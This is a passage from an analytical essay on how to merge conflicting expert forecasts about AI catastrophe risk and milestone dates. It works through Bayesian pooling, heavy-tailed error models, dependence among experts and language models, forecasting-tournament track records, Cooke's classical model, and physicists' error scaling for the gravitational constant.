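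Extremising the logarithmic pool away from a shared prior gives the same results for 1% and 10%, because the two formulas are identical when the evidence is independent. The supra-Bayesian derivation makes clear that p₀ has to be the probability both groups would have given before they gathered their separate evidence, and nobody recorded that probability.

The estimates of people who debated for eight weeks are probably not independent. Easwaran and colleagues show how discussion can lead to double counting. Suppose three people with independent evidence have credences of 80%, 60% and 60%. The first should move to 90% after hearing the other two. But if the other two have already used Upco on each other, both now say 69%. If the first person treats those two credences as independent, they move to 95%.

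The table's last column assumes that the groups share some evidence. It treats their evidence as two normally distributed signals with equal precision and a correlation of 0.5. Each group's change in log-odds then gets a weight of two-thirds instead of 1, and the results are much closer together, from 0.92% to 4.3%. As the correlation approaches 1, the weights approach one-half, the starting probability drops out and every row gives 1.7%, which is the logarithmic pool. However, these groups disagree more than two groups with the same starting point and nearly identical evidence should.

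The assumption of a shared starting point may be the weakest part of the calculation. If the sceptics started close to 0.12% and the concerned group close to 20%, neither group's figure reflects much evidence or gives a reader much reason to move from their own prior. The organisers also chose participants for their views, and could probably have filled both groups whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so a reader can learn little from the two medians, although the participants' arguments may still be informative.

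### The date case with normal errors

For the date case, suppose the reader starts with a flat prior, which favours no year over any other, and treats each expert's central date as the true date plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 3 years. If the errors are independent, the reader's updated distribution is centred on 2042 with a standard deviation of 3/√2, or about 2.1 years. Its 90% range is about 2038.5–2045.5.

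The reader is now more certain than either expert, even though the experts contradict each other, and is confident in a period to which each expert gave only about a 1.5% chance. The range is narrower because two independent estimates of the same quantity contain more information than one. But when the errors are normal with known variance, the width of the range doesn't depend on how far apart the estimates are, so the reader would be just as certain if A and B had agreed on 2042.

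Allowing for dependence between the experts' errors helps little. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.6 years and the 90% range is about 2037.7–2046.3. As the correlation approaches 1, the range widens only to 2037–2047, the same as the logarithmic pool's.

Correlation also makes the conflict harder to explain. With independent errors of this size, the experts' central dates would differ by 20 years or more in about one case in 400,000. A correlation of 0.5 reduces that to about one in 40 billion, because correlated errors tend to move both dates in the same direction. A reader who sees such a gap should doubt the assumptions about the errors.

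### Compromising or taking sides

A Student-t distribution is one way to express that doubt. It can be seen as a normal distribution whose spread is uncertain, and its heavier tails give more probability to very large errors. Fewer degrees of freedom make the tails heavier. In *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (1983), Lindley showed the advantages of t-distributions over normal ones when each expert gives a mean and a standard deviation.

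With t-distributions that have 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 3 years, the reader's distribution for the date has two peaks, near 2033.5 and 2050.5, and a 90% range of about 2030–2054. About 35% of the probability falls in each expert's original range and 28% in the decade between them, where the linear pool puts less than 5%. A compromise date is therefore more probable than under the linear pool, but 2042 is no longer the best guess.

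The middle 90% of this t-distribution is about 14 years wide, so these errors are larger than the experts' own ten-year ranges imply. Reducing the scale to 2.1 years makes the width match those ranges. The peaks are then near 2032.7 and 2051.3, and are about six times as high as the low point between them, up from about twice as high.

If both experts' errors have scale s and ν degrees of freedom, the reader's distribution has two peaks when the experts' central dates are more than 2s√ν apart, and one otherwise. With s = 3 and ν = 3, this distance is 10.4 years, so experts 8 years apart would produce a single peak at the midpoint. With the same s, experts 20 years apart produce two peaks if there are 11 degrees of freedom and one if there are 12. The change is gradual, since the distribution is almost flat on top near the threshold, but no reader of AI forecasts has enough data to know which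 side of the threshold to be on.

Statisticians study this effect under the name of conflict resolution. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, traces the use of heavy tails to Bruno de Finetti in 1961 and a first analysis to Lindley in 1968, followed by formal theory from Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review the results in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. Models based on normal distributions usually produce a compromise between the conflicting sources, which O'Hagan and Pericchi consider unrealistic if it contradicts both. In heavy-tailed models, the estimate typically follows one source, and the other loses some or all of its influence as the conflict becomes more extreme.

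The date case is evenly balanced, so the reader keeps both peaks. To take a side, the reader must treat the experts differently. Suppose the reader still models A's errors as normal with a standard deviation of 3 years but models B's with the t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, perhaps because B has little experience of the subject. The resulting distribution has a single peak near 2033.8, close to A's date. Swapping the two error models moves the peak to about 2050.2. The experts' stated dates and ranges are the same in both calculations, so which side the reader takes depends entirely on whose large errors the reader considers plausible.

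Moving B's date further away reduces its influence. If B said 2152 instead of 2052, the peak would be near 2032.3, even closer to A's date, whereas with normal errors for both experts it would be at 2092. An ordinary reader's judgment would probably be closer to the heavy-tailed result, since an expert whose date is 120 years from a trusted colleague's is more likely to have misunderstood the question than to deserve half the weight.

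Another independent expert can also break the tie. Suppose a third expert says 2034 and all three have t-distributed errors with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 3 years. The later peak disappears, leaving one near 2034. With normal errors, the third expert would only move the central date to about 2039.

Gagnon adds that replacing a normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one should give similar answers when there is no conflict. This suits expert surveys because a reader can choose the method in advance and lose little if the experts turn out to agree. But O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the formal results cover only fairly simple models, so they are of limited help with a detailed model of AI progress.

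### Dependence and the language models

A third expert settles the date case only if that expert has independent information. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, considers high dependence typical of expert opinions and shows that m dependent experts provide as much information as m or fewer independent ones. If the experts are equally precise and every pair of errors has correlation r, the equivalent number of independent experts is m/(1 + (m − 1)r). When r is 0.5, this number stays below 2 however many experts there are.

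When some experts are more precise than others, dependence can push the best estimate outside the range of their dates. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), Winkler found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to how dependent the sources are. For example, if A and B have normal errors with standard deviations of 3 and 6 years and a correlation of 0.8, the best estimate is about 2025, earlier than either expert's date. B's late date suggests that B's error is large and positive, and since the errors are strongly correlated, A's date is probably too late as well. The arithmetic is correct, but 2025 has already passed, so the assumed correlation is suspect.

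Robert Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) traces dependence among experts to its most common source, the information they share. Language models are an extreme case, because they learn from much of the same text. The 241 models Kauk surveyed in November 2026 gave a median risk of 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The AI researchers' answers varied about five times as much.

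Suppose the 241 models were independent experts and each had moved from 1% to 10%, which multiplies the odds by 11. A reader who started at 1% and updated on all of them would end at odds of about 10²⁴⁹ to 1 in favour of catastrophe. If the models had all started at 20%, the same 10% estimates would give odds of more than 10⁸⁵ to 1 against it. Neither result is credible, so nobody should treat the models as independent.

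With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of models, the 241 models count as two independent experts, and a reader who starts at 1% moves to about 55%. With a correlation of 0.9, they count as 1.1 experts, and the reader moves to about 13%. If the models only repeat polls the reader has already taken into account, the reader's estimate shouldn't change.

Some evidence supports Kauk's view that the models echo what people have written. The models referred to surveys, polls, experts or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and the true share may be higher because the study did not examine their longer reasoning. They may also have seen the question and its published answers in training. Extra reasoning barely changed their estimates, as one would expect if they were recalling a familiar figure, though a well-considered view could also be this stable.

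The models' 10% matches neither the median nor the mean of the researchers' answers, so they didn't just copy one survey result. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text that models process) to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Perhaps the more capable models have relevant information that the others lack, but they may also have been trained on different text or trained differently to answer such questions. The models' close agreement is therefore weak evidence that the risk is near 10%, and doesn't cancel out the much wider disagreement among researchers.

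### Is the likelihood invented?

An obvious objection to the supra-Bayesian approach is that readers have to make up most of its inputs. Easwaran and colleagues, who accept Bayesian updating as the ideal, concede that real people probably don't have the necessary likelihoods. Someone who has just met a professor from Helsinki can't have prior beliefs about what that person thinks. Even with only two yes-or-no statements and two other people who give their probabilities in tenths, a full model needs credences in over 300,000 possibilities. Neyman notes that people often lack a full model of how pieces of evidence are related, but still have to form beliefs.

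The usual reply is that pooling depends on the same assumptions without stating them. A reader who starts at 1% in the catastrophe case and adopts the linear pool of 10.06% behaves as if the two groups' answers were 11 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Adopting the logarithmic pool instead implies a factor of only 1.7. A reader who starts at 20% and adopts the linear pool behaves as if the same answers were less than half as likely if a catastrophe is coming. One reader is treating the answers as evidence for a catastrophe and the other as evidence against it, so at least one of them needs to explain why.

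Averaging as a general policy has a further problem. If the reader's prior isn't 0% or 100%, some likelihood will reproduce the linear pool for any single pair of answers. But Easwaran and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio that reproducing it for every pair requires restrictive and implausible prior beliefs. People who average to avoid inventing a likelihood may therefore be following a rule that no sensible likelihood supports.

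The reply shows that averaging is no more neutral than updating, but it doesn't make an invented likelihood accurate. The 2.9% result looks precise, which can easily hide how much it depends on the starting probability of 1%. Repeating the calculation with several starting probabilities and correlations is more honest, as in the table for the catastrophe case, where the results run from 0.27% to 23%. Analysts can learn something about experts' bias and precision by asking them questions with known answers, but this would not reveal the probability of catastrophe that the two groups started from.

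## Reading the conflict as a sign that someone is miscalibrated

When two experts' ranges don't overlap, a reader might give up on merging them and conclude that one of the experts is wrong. For dates and other measurable quantities, this conclusion is reasonable because at most one of the ranges can contain the true value. Finding out which expert is wrong takes a track record, and the existing records on AI are mixed.

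### What disjoint ranges prove

Suppose two calibrated experts each give 90% ranges for the same 100 questions. Of their 200 ranges, 20 should miss the truth. If the two ranges for a question don't overlap, at least one of them must miss. The experts' ranges can therefore fail to overlap on at most 20 questions, and they can reach 20 only if the experts never miss on the same question. If their misses are independent, the limit falls to 19, because at least one expert misses on 1 − 0.9² = 19% of questions.

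When three ranges are mutually disjoint, at least two must miss the true value. If each range misses 10% of the time and the misses are independent, all three can be disjoint on at most 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of questions.

The table gives the largest share of questions on which calibrated experts can conflict in these ways. The last column instead gives a typical rate, assuming two experts with equally wide ranges and independent, normally distributed errors.

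| Level of the ranges | Two disjoint, any experts | Two disjoint, independent misses | Three mutually disjoint, independent misses | Two disjoint, typical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 75% | 50% | 34% |
| 80% | 40% | 36% | 10.4% | 7% |
| 90% | 20% | 19% | 2.8% | 2% |
| 99% | 2% | 2% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A conflict between 50% ranges is therefore weak evidence that anyone is miscalibrated. For example, Brendan Halstead's middle 50% range for advanced AI doesn't overlap with the expert panel's, but two calibrated forecasters could easily differ like this even when forecasting the same milestone.

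The 90% ranges in the date case are stronger evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that A and B have stated their errors correctly and a 50% chance that their real errors are twice as large. Their 90% ranges would fail to overlap about 2% of the time if the stated errors are right and 24% of the time if the real ones are double. Seeing ranges that don't overlap should therefore raise the reader's credence that the errors are understated from 50% to 92%. But the conflict is symmetrical, so it doesn't indicate whether A, B or both are overconfident.

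This calculation is also valid only if nobody picked the pair because they disagreed. Twenty experts form 190 pairs, and at a rate of 2%, about four of those pairs will have ranges that don't overlap even if everyone is calibrated. A journalist who interviews the experts with the earliest and latest forecasts will find a conflict, but it doesn't show that either expert is miscalibrated.

With a larger group, it is better to count everyone. If no date lies in more than k of n experts' ranges, at least n − k of the experts must be wrong. For example, if ten experts give 90% ranges and no date lies in more than six of them, at least four experts are wrong whatever the date turns out to be. Ten calibrated experts whose misses were independent would have four or more misses on only 1.3% of questions. If their misses were related, this could happen on at most 25% of questions, because the group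 would still average one miss per question.

### Why the catastrophe case is different

The counting argument applies only when there is a true value that a range can contain. A range for the probability of a one-off event has no such value to contain or exclude, so it can't be too narrow in the way a range of dates can.

Two forecasters can also give very different single probabilities without either being miscalibrated. Suppose one forecaster answers 20% to each of 100 questions, and 20 of the events happen. A better-informed forecaster might answer 0.12% for the 80 that don't happen and 99% for most of the others. Both could be calibrated, and their answers would differ this much because the first forecaster knows less.

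Differences in information don't explain the catastrophe case well, because the two groups had shared what they knew. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners who start from the same prior and know each other's credences can't keep disagreeing. So either the groups started from different priors, which would not be a fault, or at least one of them reasoned badly.

### The tournament's short-range record

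The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best direct test of the two camps. Superforecasters in the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI far lower than AI experts did. The tournament also included short-range questions on AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

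Overall, the two groups did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The questions were hard enough to show differences in accuracy, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and superforecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

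| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster can't consistently give four events together a higher probability than the least likely of them. If we treat each group as one person, the superforecasters gave the four events together at most a 2.3% chance, and the experts at most 8.6%. So the superforecasters were probably miscalibrated about AI progress, while the case against the experts is weaker.

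The size of the experts' advantage is less clear. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts would have given the combination about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four depend heavily on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counting them as a single typical question reduces the ratio to about 3.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the climate questions. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the corresponding forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts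 more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The results therefore seem to reflect a difference in outlook more than in skill.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which made these algorithms hard to beat. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm. The gain from combining forecasts was several times the gap between the groups, which is a point in favour of pooling.

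All the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk were close to zero, so this record does not help a reader choose between the camps. With at most 169 participants, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.1, and noise in the accuracy scores would hide a somewhat larger one. But a strong link, such as all the best forecasters being sceptics, would probably have shown up.

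Another test of AI forecasts had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. This counts against the idea that superforecasters were unlucky once and then corrected themselves, at least on benchmarks.

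### How the panel's forecasts for 2026 are turning out

The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had seen several more years of AI progress than the tournament's participants, but they still seem to have expected too little of it. In the fourth wave, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

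A reader of that post replied that the jump was smaller than it looked. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them. The reply is fair, since a score on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. But the panellists were forecasting the best single model, and their forecasts were too low by more than half.

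In the eighth wave, panellists forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR measures this length by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR had raised the record to 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, after testing a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record can't fall, and with over seven months left, a further rise of only 18 minutes would bring it to the experts' median.

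The most striking miss concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In August and September 2025, panellists estimated the probability that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one. According to LEAP, the experts' medians were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

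AI solved two of the problems within about 15 months. The first solution was OpenAI's proof in September 2026 that the equations of fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", covered in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. Kai Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Forecasters had been slow to adjust even by then. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi (2026) quotes the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters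 still expected a proof in 2035 one week earlier.

The panel's question may nevertheless resolve as "no" for 2027. Under the rules in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, it resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that someone has found a solution with AI, and a majority of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

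The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the fluid problem only "apparently" settled. In December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been found and formally verified, but stressed that people had yet to understand it and that its evaluation would be unhurried. The Forecasting Research Institute might accept the update as a credible report. It might instead wait for a prize, which can't come for the Riemann hypothesis before November 2028 because Clay's rules require at least two years after publication.

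This makes the low forecasts harder to interpret. Many panellists who gave low probabilities mentioned the two-year rule, and a panellist who expected a proof by 2027 but no official verdict could reasonably have answered 10%. Others were wrong about the mathematics itself. They argued that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or that current AI could not come up with deep new concepts.

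Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers to the Millennium question, so it supports correcting all their forecasts towards faster progress rather than favouring one group. For AI risk, the size of the correction depends on how much the risk rises with faster progress. The panel's median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 was 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, so a reader who becomes certain of rapid progress should move towards 10%, which is still well below the most worried estimates.

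### Are experts' ranges usually too narrow?

The conflict in the date case would be unsurprising if most experts gave ranges that were too narrow, and some evidence suggests they do. Only about a quarter of the experts in Cooke's panels passed the calibration test. Those experts came from many fields, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

One likely cause of overly narrow ranges is that people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it. Williams and colleagues describe an elicitation method that asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before the median, partly to reduce this effect. Surveys of AI experts that ask only for a median and quartiles do less to reduce it.

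Crowds seem to do better than individuals. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts can therefore be accurate on average and still do poorly on the few questions that matter most.

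A reader who knows how often an expert's ranges miss the truth can correct those ranges. Suppose that A's and B's 90% ranges have contained the truth only half the time. If their errors are normally distributed, the real standard deviation is about 2.4 times the stated one (1.645/0.674). A's corrected range is then about 2020–2044, though only the future part is relevant, and B's is about 2040–2064. These overlap from 2040 to 2044, so the conflict almost disappears.

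However, when forecasters have been wrong about AI benchmarks, they have mostly expected too little progress. If B belongs to a group that has repeatedly made this error, B's whole range should move earlier rather than widen equally on both sides. How far it should move is hard to judge, because AI can pass a benchmark years before it can do the job the benchmark was meant to represent.

### Weighting experts by their record

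Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. Each expert receives a calibration score and an information score, and the expert's weight in a linear pool is proportional to the product of the two. The analyst can also exclude anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

The calibration score measures how surprising the expert's misses would be if the expert were calibrated. Suppose experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of q seed questions. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If sⱼ is the share of true answers that actually fell into bin j and pⱼ is the expected share, the discrepancy is

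D = Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ).

For a calibrated expert, 2qD approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability of a discrepancy at least this large arising by chance. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.

Suppose a cautious expert and a bold expert answer ten seed questions. Nine of the true answers fall inside the cautious expert's 90% ranges, five in the lower half and four in the upper half, and one falls above. The cautious expert's calibration score is 0.68. Only five fall inside the bold expert's ranges, three in the lower half and two in the upper half, while two fall below and three above. The bold expert's calibration score is 0.014. Even if the bold expert's narrow ranges result in twice the information score, the cautious expert gets 96% of the weight and the bold expert gets 4%.

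If A were the cautious expert in the date case and B the bold one, the pooled 90% range would be about 2027–2039 instead of 2028–2056. Ten questions would then have almost eliminated B's view from the pool.

According to Williams and colleagues, the critics Bolger and Rowe argue that ten seed questions can't show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Robert Clemen thinks the method probably needs more than ten questions to work well.

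Tests of the model have had mixed results. In 2008, Clemen found that its weights gave more informative but less well-calibrated distributions than equal weights did. In 2009, Lin and Cheng found that the two performed about equally well. Both studies found that combining the experts with either set of weights beat relying on the single best expert, which suggests that choosing one expert is a poor way to resolve a conflict. Cooke found that the model outperformed weights based on citations.

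Williams and colleagues compared the model against equal weighting and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which experts discuss their forecasts and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe. All three methods beat the individual experts, and the Sheffield method did best. But this was only one exercise, and discussion seems less promising for AI risk, since the two groups in the catastrophe case were still far apart after their discussion.

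For AI, the choice of seed questions may matter more than their number. In the adversarial collaboration that supplies the figures for the catastrophe case, the concerned participants were all domain experts and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. If we weight the two groups by the overall accuracy of experts and superforecasters in the tournament, the weights are equal and the linear pool is about 10%. If we use only the four AI outcomes, the factor of 3 in the experts' favour gives the concerned group a weight of 74% and raises the pool to 15%. The factor of 65 raises it to nearly 20%.

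There are reasonable arguments for each choice. Questions from the same field are usually better seeds than questions from neighbouring ones, which favours using the AI outcomes. But those outcomes are about how capable AI would be by 2025, and a sceptic might expect very capable AI and still think people will keep control of it. Accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions showed no link with views on long-term risk, so there is little reason to think either set of weights improves the estimate.

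AI forecasters could help with the shortage of data. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. They can answer the thousands of seed questions needed to meet Bolger and Rowe's criticism. But Alexander points out that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on other kinds of question. An AI forecaster with an excellent record on elections has much the same problem as a human superforecaster in forecasting human extinction.

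### Scores that don't need outcomes

For questions that won't resolve in time, researchers sometimes score forecasters against each other's answers, which is called peer prediction or intersubjective scoring. In the simplest version, each forecaster tries to predict the median answer of another group of careful forecasters. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, each forecaster does best by working hard too, because a good estimate of the truth is also a good guess at the other group's answer.

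In a subtler version, the psychologist Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", people give their own answer and predict the share of others who will give each answer. Answers earn more when they are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel answer "yes" when the average prediction was 20%. Each "yes" earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and each "no" earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. If they do, those who believe "yes" will expect the rest of the panel to underestimate how many others believe it, and so expect to score best by answering honestly.

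The expert panel uses a related method for opinions that have no clear outcome. In the first wave, panellists listed the main cognitive limitations of AI. In the next wave, they forecast what share of the panel would call each limitation serious in January 2031. The panel's later vote serves as the answer because there is no objective one.

These scores can reward effort and honesty, but they can't reveal a mistake that the whole group shares. Under the simplest version, the panellists who turned out to be right on the Millennium question would have scored worst. A panellist who privately believed that AI would probably solve a problem by 2027, and who knew that most colleagues didn't, would have done best by answering about 10%.

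They also fail to settle a conflict between two groups that each agree internally. In the catastrophe case, if the organisers scored participants by closeness to their own group's median, someone who answered 0.12% and someone who answered 20% could both receive perfect scores. Scoring each group against the other's median wouldn't show which view is true either, but it would reward people for predicting their opponents' answers. That may be useful, since people who can't do this probably haven't understood their opponents' arguments.

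### How each side explains the other's error

With no outcomes to settle the debate, each side has its own explanation of why the other is wrong. Sceptics point out that people who find AI frightening are more likely to study it, and then spend their careers among others who feel the same. Researchers' high estimates may partly reflect who entered the field and what is comfortable to say there. The tournament gives this some support, since its experts were over four times as likely as its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meeting.

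The concerned side can reply that selection affects superforecasters too. They earned the title in short-range tournaments, where drastic change was rare, and that may favour people who are slow to expect anything unprecedented. Concern about AI also doesn't seem to have distorted the tournament experts' forecasts of AI progress, which were closer to the truth than the superforecasters'. A sceptic might answer that the experts were right about AI progress only because they tend to expect dramatic change, since experts were also too optimistic about climate technology. The climate result is only suggestive, though, because different experts may have answered the two sets of questions.

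The concerned side mainly criticises sceptics for relying too much on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened in the past. In the Millennium question, for example, the base rate of one solution in 25 years was accurate but a poor guide, because the thing doing the mathematics had changed.

The tournament's results give sceptics a strong reply, because the algorithm that assumed no change did as well as individual forecasters who had studied the questions. Exciting arguments for change are easy to find and usually wrong. But the algorithm that extended trends compared better with the pooled forecasts than the no-change algorithm did. A trend is also a kind of base rate, and for AI capabilities it pointed to rapid progress. For existential catastrophe there is no trend to extend, so both sides have to choose which past events are relevant, and their estimates depend mostly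 on that choice.

Explaining why people hold a belief gives only weak evidence about whether it is true. Someone who joined the field out of fear may have been right to be afraid, and someone who always predicts that little will change will usually be right. A reader could discount both groups' estimates for these biases, but nobody has measured either bias well enough to know by how much.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A yes will favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a no will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (99/91).

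## Widening the range to cover the conflict

In the date case, A and B are each confident of a different decade, so at least one of them has probably left out some source of uncertainty. A reader who can't tell which expert is wrong can allow for this by adopting a wider range than either gave. The three main ways to do this are to multiply the experts' stated errors by some factor, to describe the spread of opinion among informed people, or to keep a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

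### Scaling the stated errors

Physicists often have measurements that differ by more than their stated errors allow. In 1932, Raymond Birge suggested multiplying every stated error by the same factor, large enough to make the measurements consistent. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, describe the most common choice of factor, the Birge ratio. Take n measurements xᵢ with standard errors sᵢ, and let m be their average, with each measurement weighted by 1/sᵢ². The Birge ratio is

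R = √(χ² / (n − 1)), where χ² = Σ (xᵢ − m)² / sᵢ².

If the stated errors are accurate, R is usually close to 1.

In the date case, m is 2042 and each expert's central date is 10 years from it, so χ² = 2 × (10/3)² = 22.2. Since n − 1 = 1, the ratio is √22.2, or 4.7. With independent normal errors, the combined estimate had a standard deviation of 2.1 years, and multiplying by 4.7 raises this to 10 years. This widens the 90% range from about 2038.5–2045.5 to about 2026–2058.

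With scaling, the reader becomes less certain as the experts' dates move further apart. For two equally confident experts, the scaled standard deviation is always half the distance between their central dates, whatever errors they stated. The wider estimate also scores better if the truth is near one of the experts. If the milestone came in 2034, the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, would be 4.8 years for the scaled estimate and 6.8 for the unscaled one.

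But two forecasts are very few to estimate a factor from. A standard correction for this, which uses a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, would stretch the 90% range to 1979–2105. The result also depends on how the analyst chooses the factor. This table applies four rules that Merkatas and colleagues discuss to 16 measurements of the gravitational constant G, which sets the strength of gravity, and to the date case:

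| Rule for choosing the factor | Factor for G | Factor in the date case | 90% range in the date case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birge ratio | 3.6 | 4.7 | 2026–2058 |
| Maximum likelihood | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2030–2054 |
| Smallest factor that passes a consistency test at the 5% level | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2034–2050 |
| No measurement more than two errors from the average | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2036–2048 |

The rules roughly agree for G but differ almost threefold for two forecasts. The last rule is too lenient in the date case, because A and B would still fail the consistency test after the widening. It is too strict for a large set of measurements. Merkatas and colleagues point out that 16 perfectly consistent measurements have a 53% chance of including at least one that is more than two errors from the average.

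### How physicists treat the gravitational constant

Laboratories' values for the gravitational constant, G, vary about four times as much as their stated errors suggest. CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for physical constants, therefore widens the errors. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012) multiplied the errors of 11 measurements by 14, so that the lowest and highest would be about two widened standard errors from the recommended value. The committee did this because the measurements disagreed, and it had found no other problem with any of them.

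In 2018, the committee multiplied the uncertainties of 16 measurements of G by 3.9, and it kept that factor in *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) because there were no new data. Such factors are routine, but the one for G is unusually large. *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026) gives factors of 1.7 for measurements of frequencies in simple atoms and 2.5 for the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism.

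Laboratories can account only for the errors they know about, and metrologists call the rest "dark uncertainty". Measurements of G are good evidence that it exists. One team realised years later that it had miscalculated two effects, and raised its stated error by almost 80%. Another had applied a correction twice. After the teams fixed these mistakes, their results were still the two furthest from the average relative to their stated errors. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (2026) reanalysed the measurements and again found much more scatter than the stated errors allow, but found no physical cause.

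CODATA's 1998 value for the gravitational constant, G, is the closest parallel to a dispute with one extreme expert. According to *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024), one very precise measurement was far from the rest. Including it gave an average of 6.6827 (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²), with a Birge ratio of 23.6. CODATA left it out, which gave 6.673, but multiplied the error by 37 to account for it. More recent measurements put G near 6.674, so CODATA was right to exclude the outlier. It didn't need to be sure of this, because its range was wide enough to allow for being wrong.

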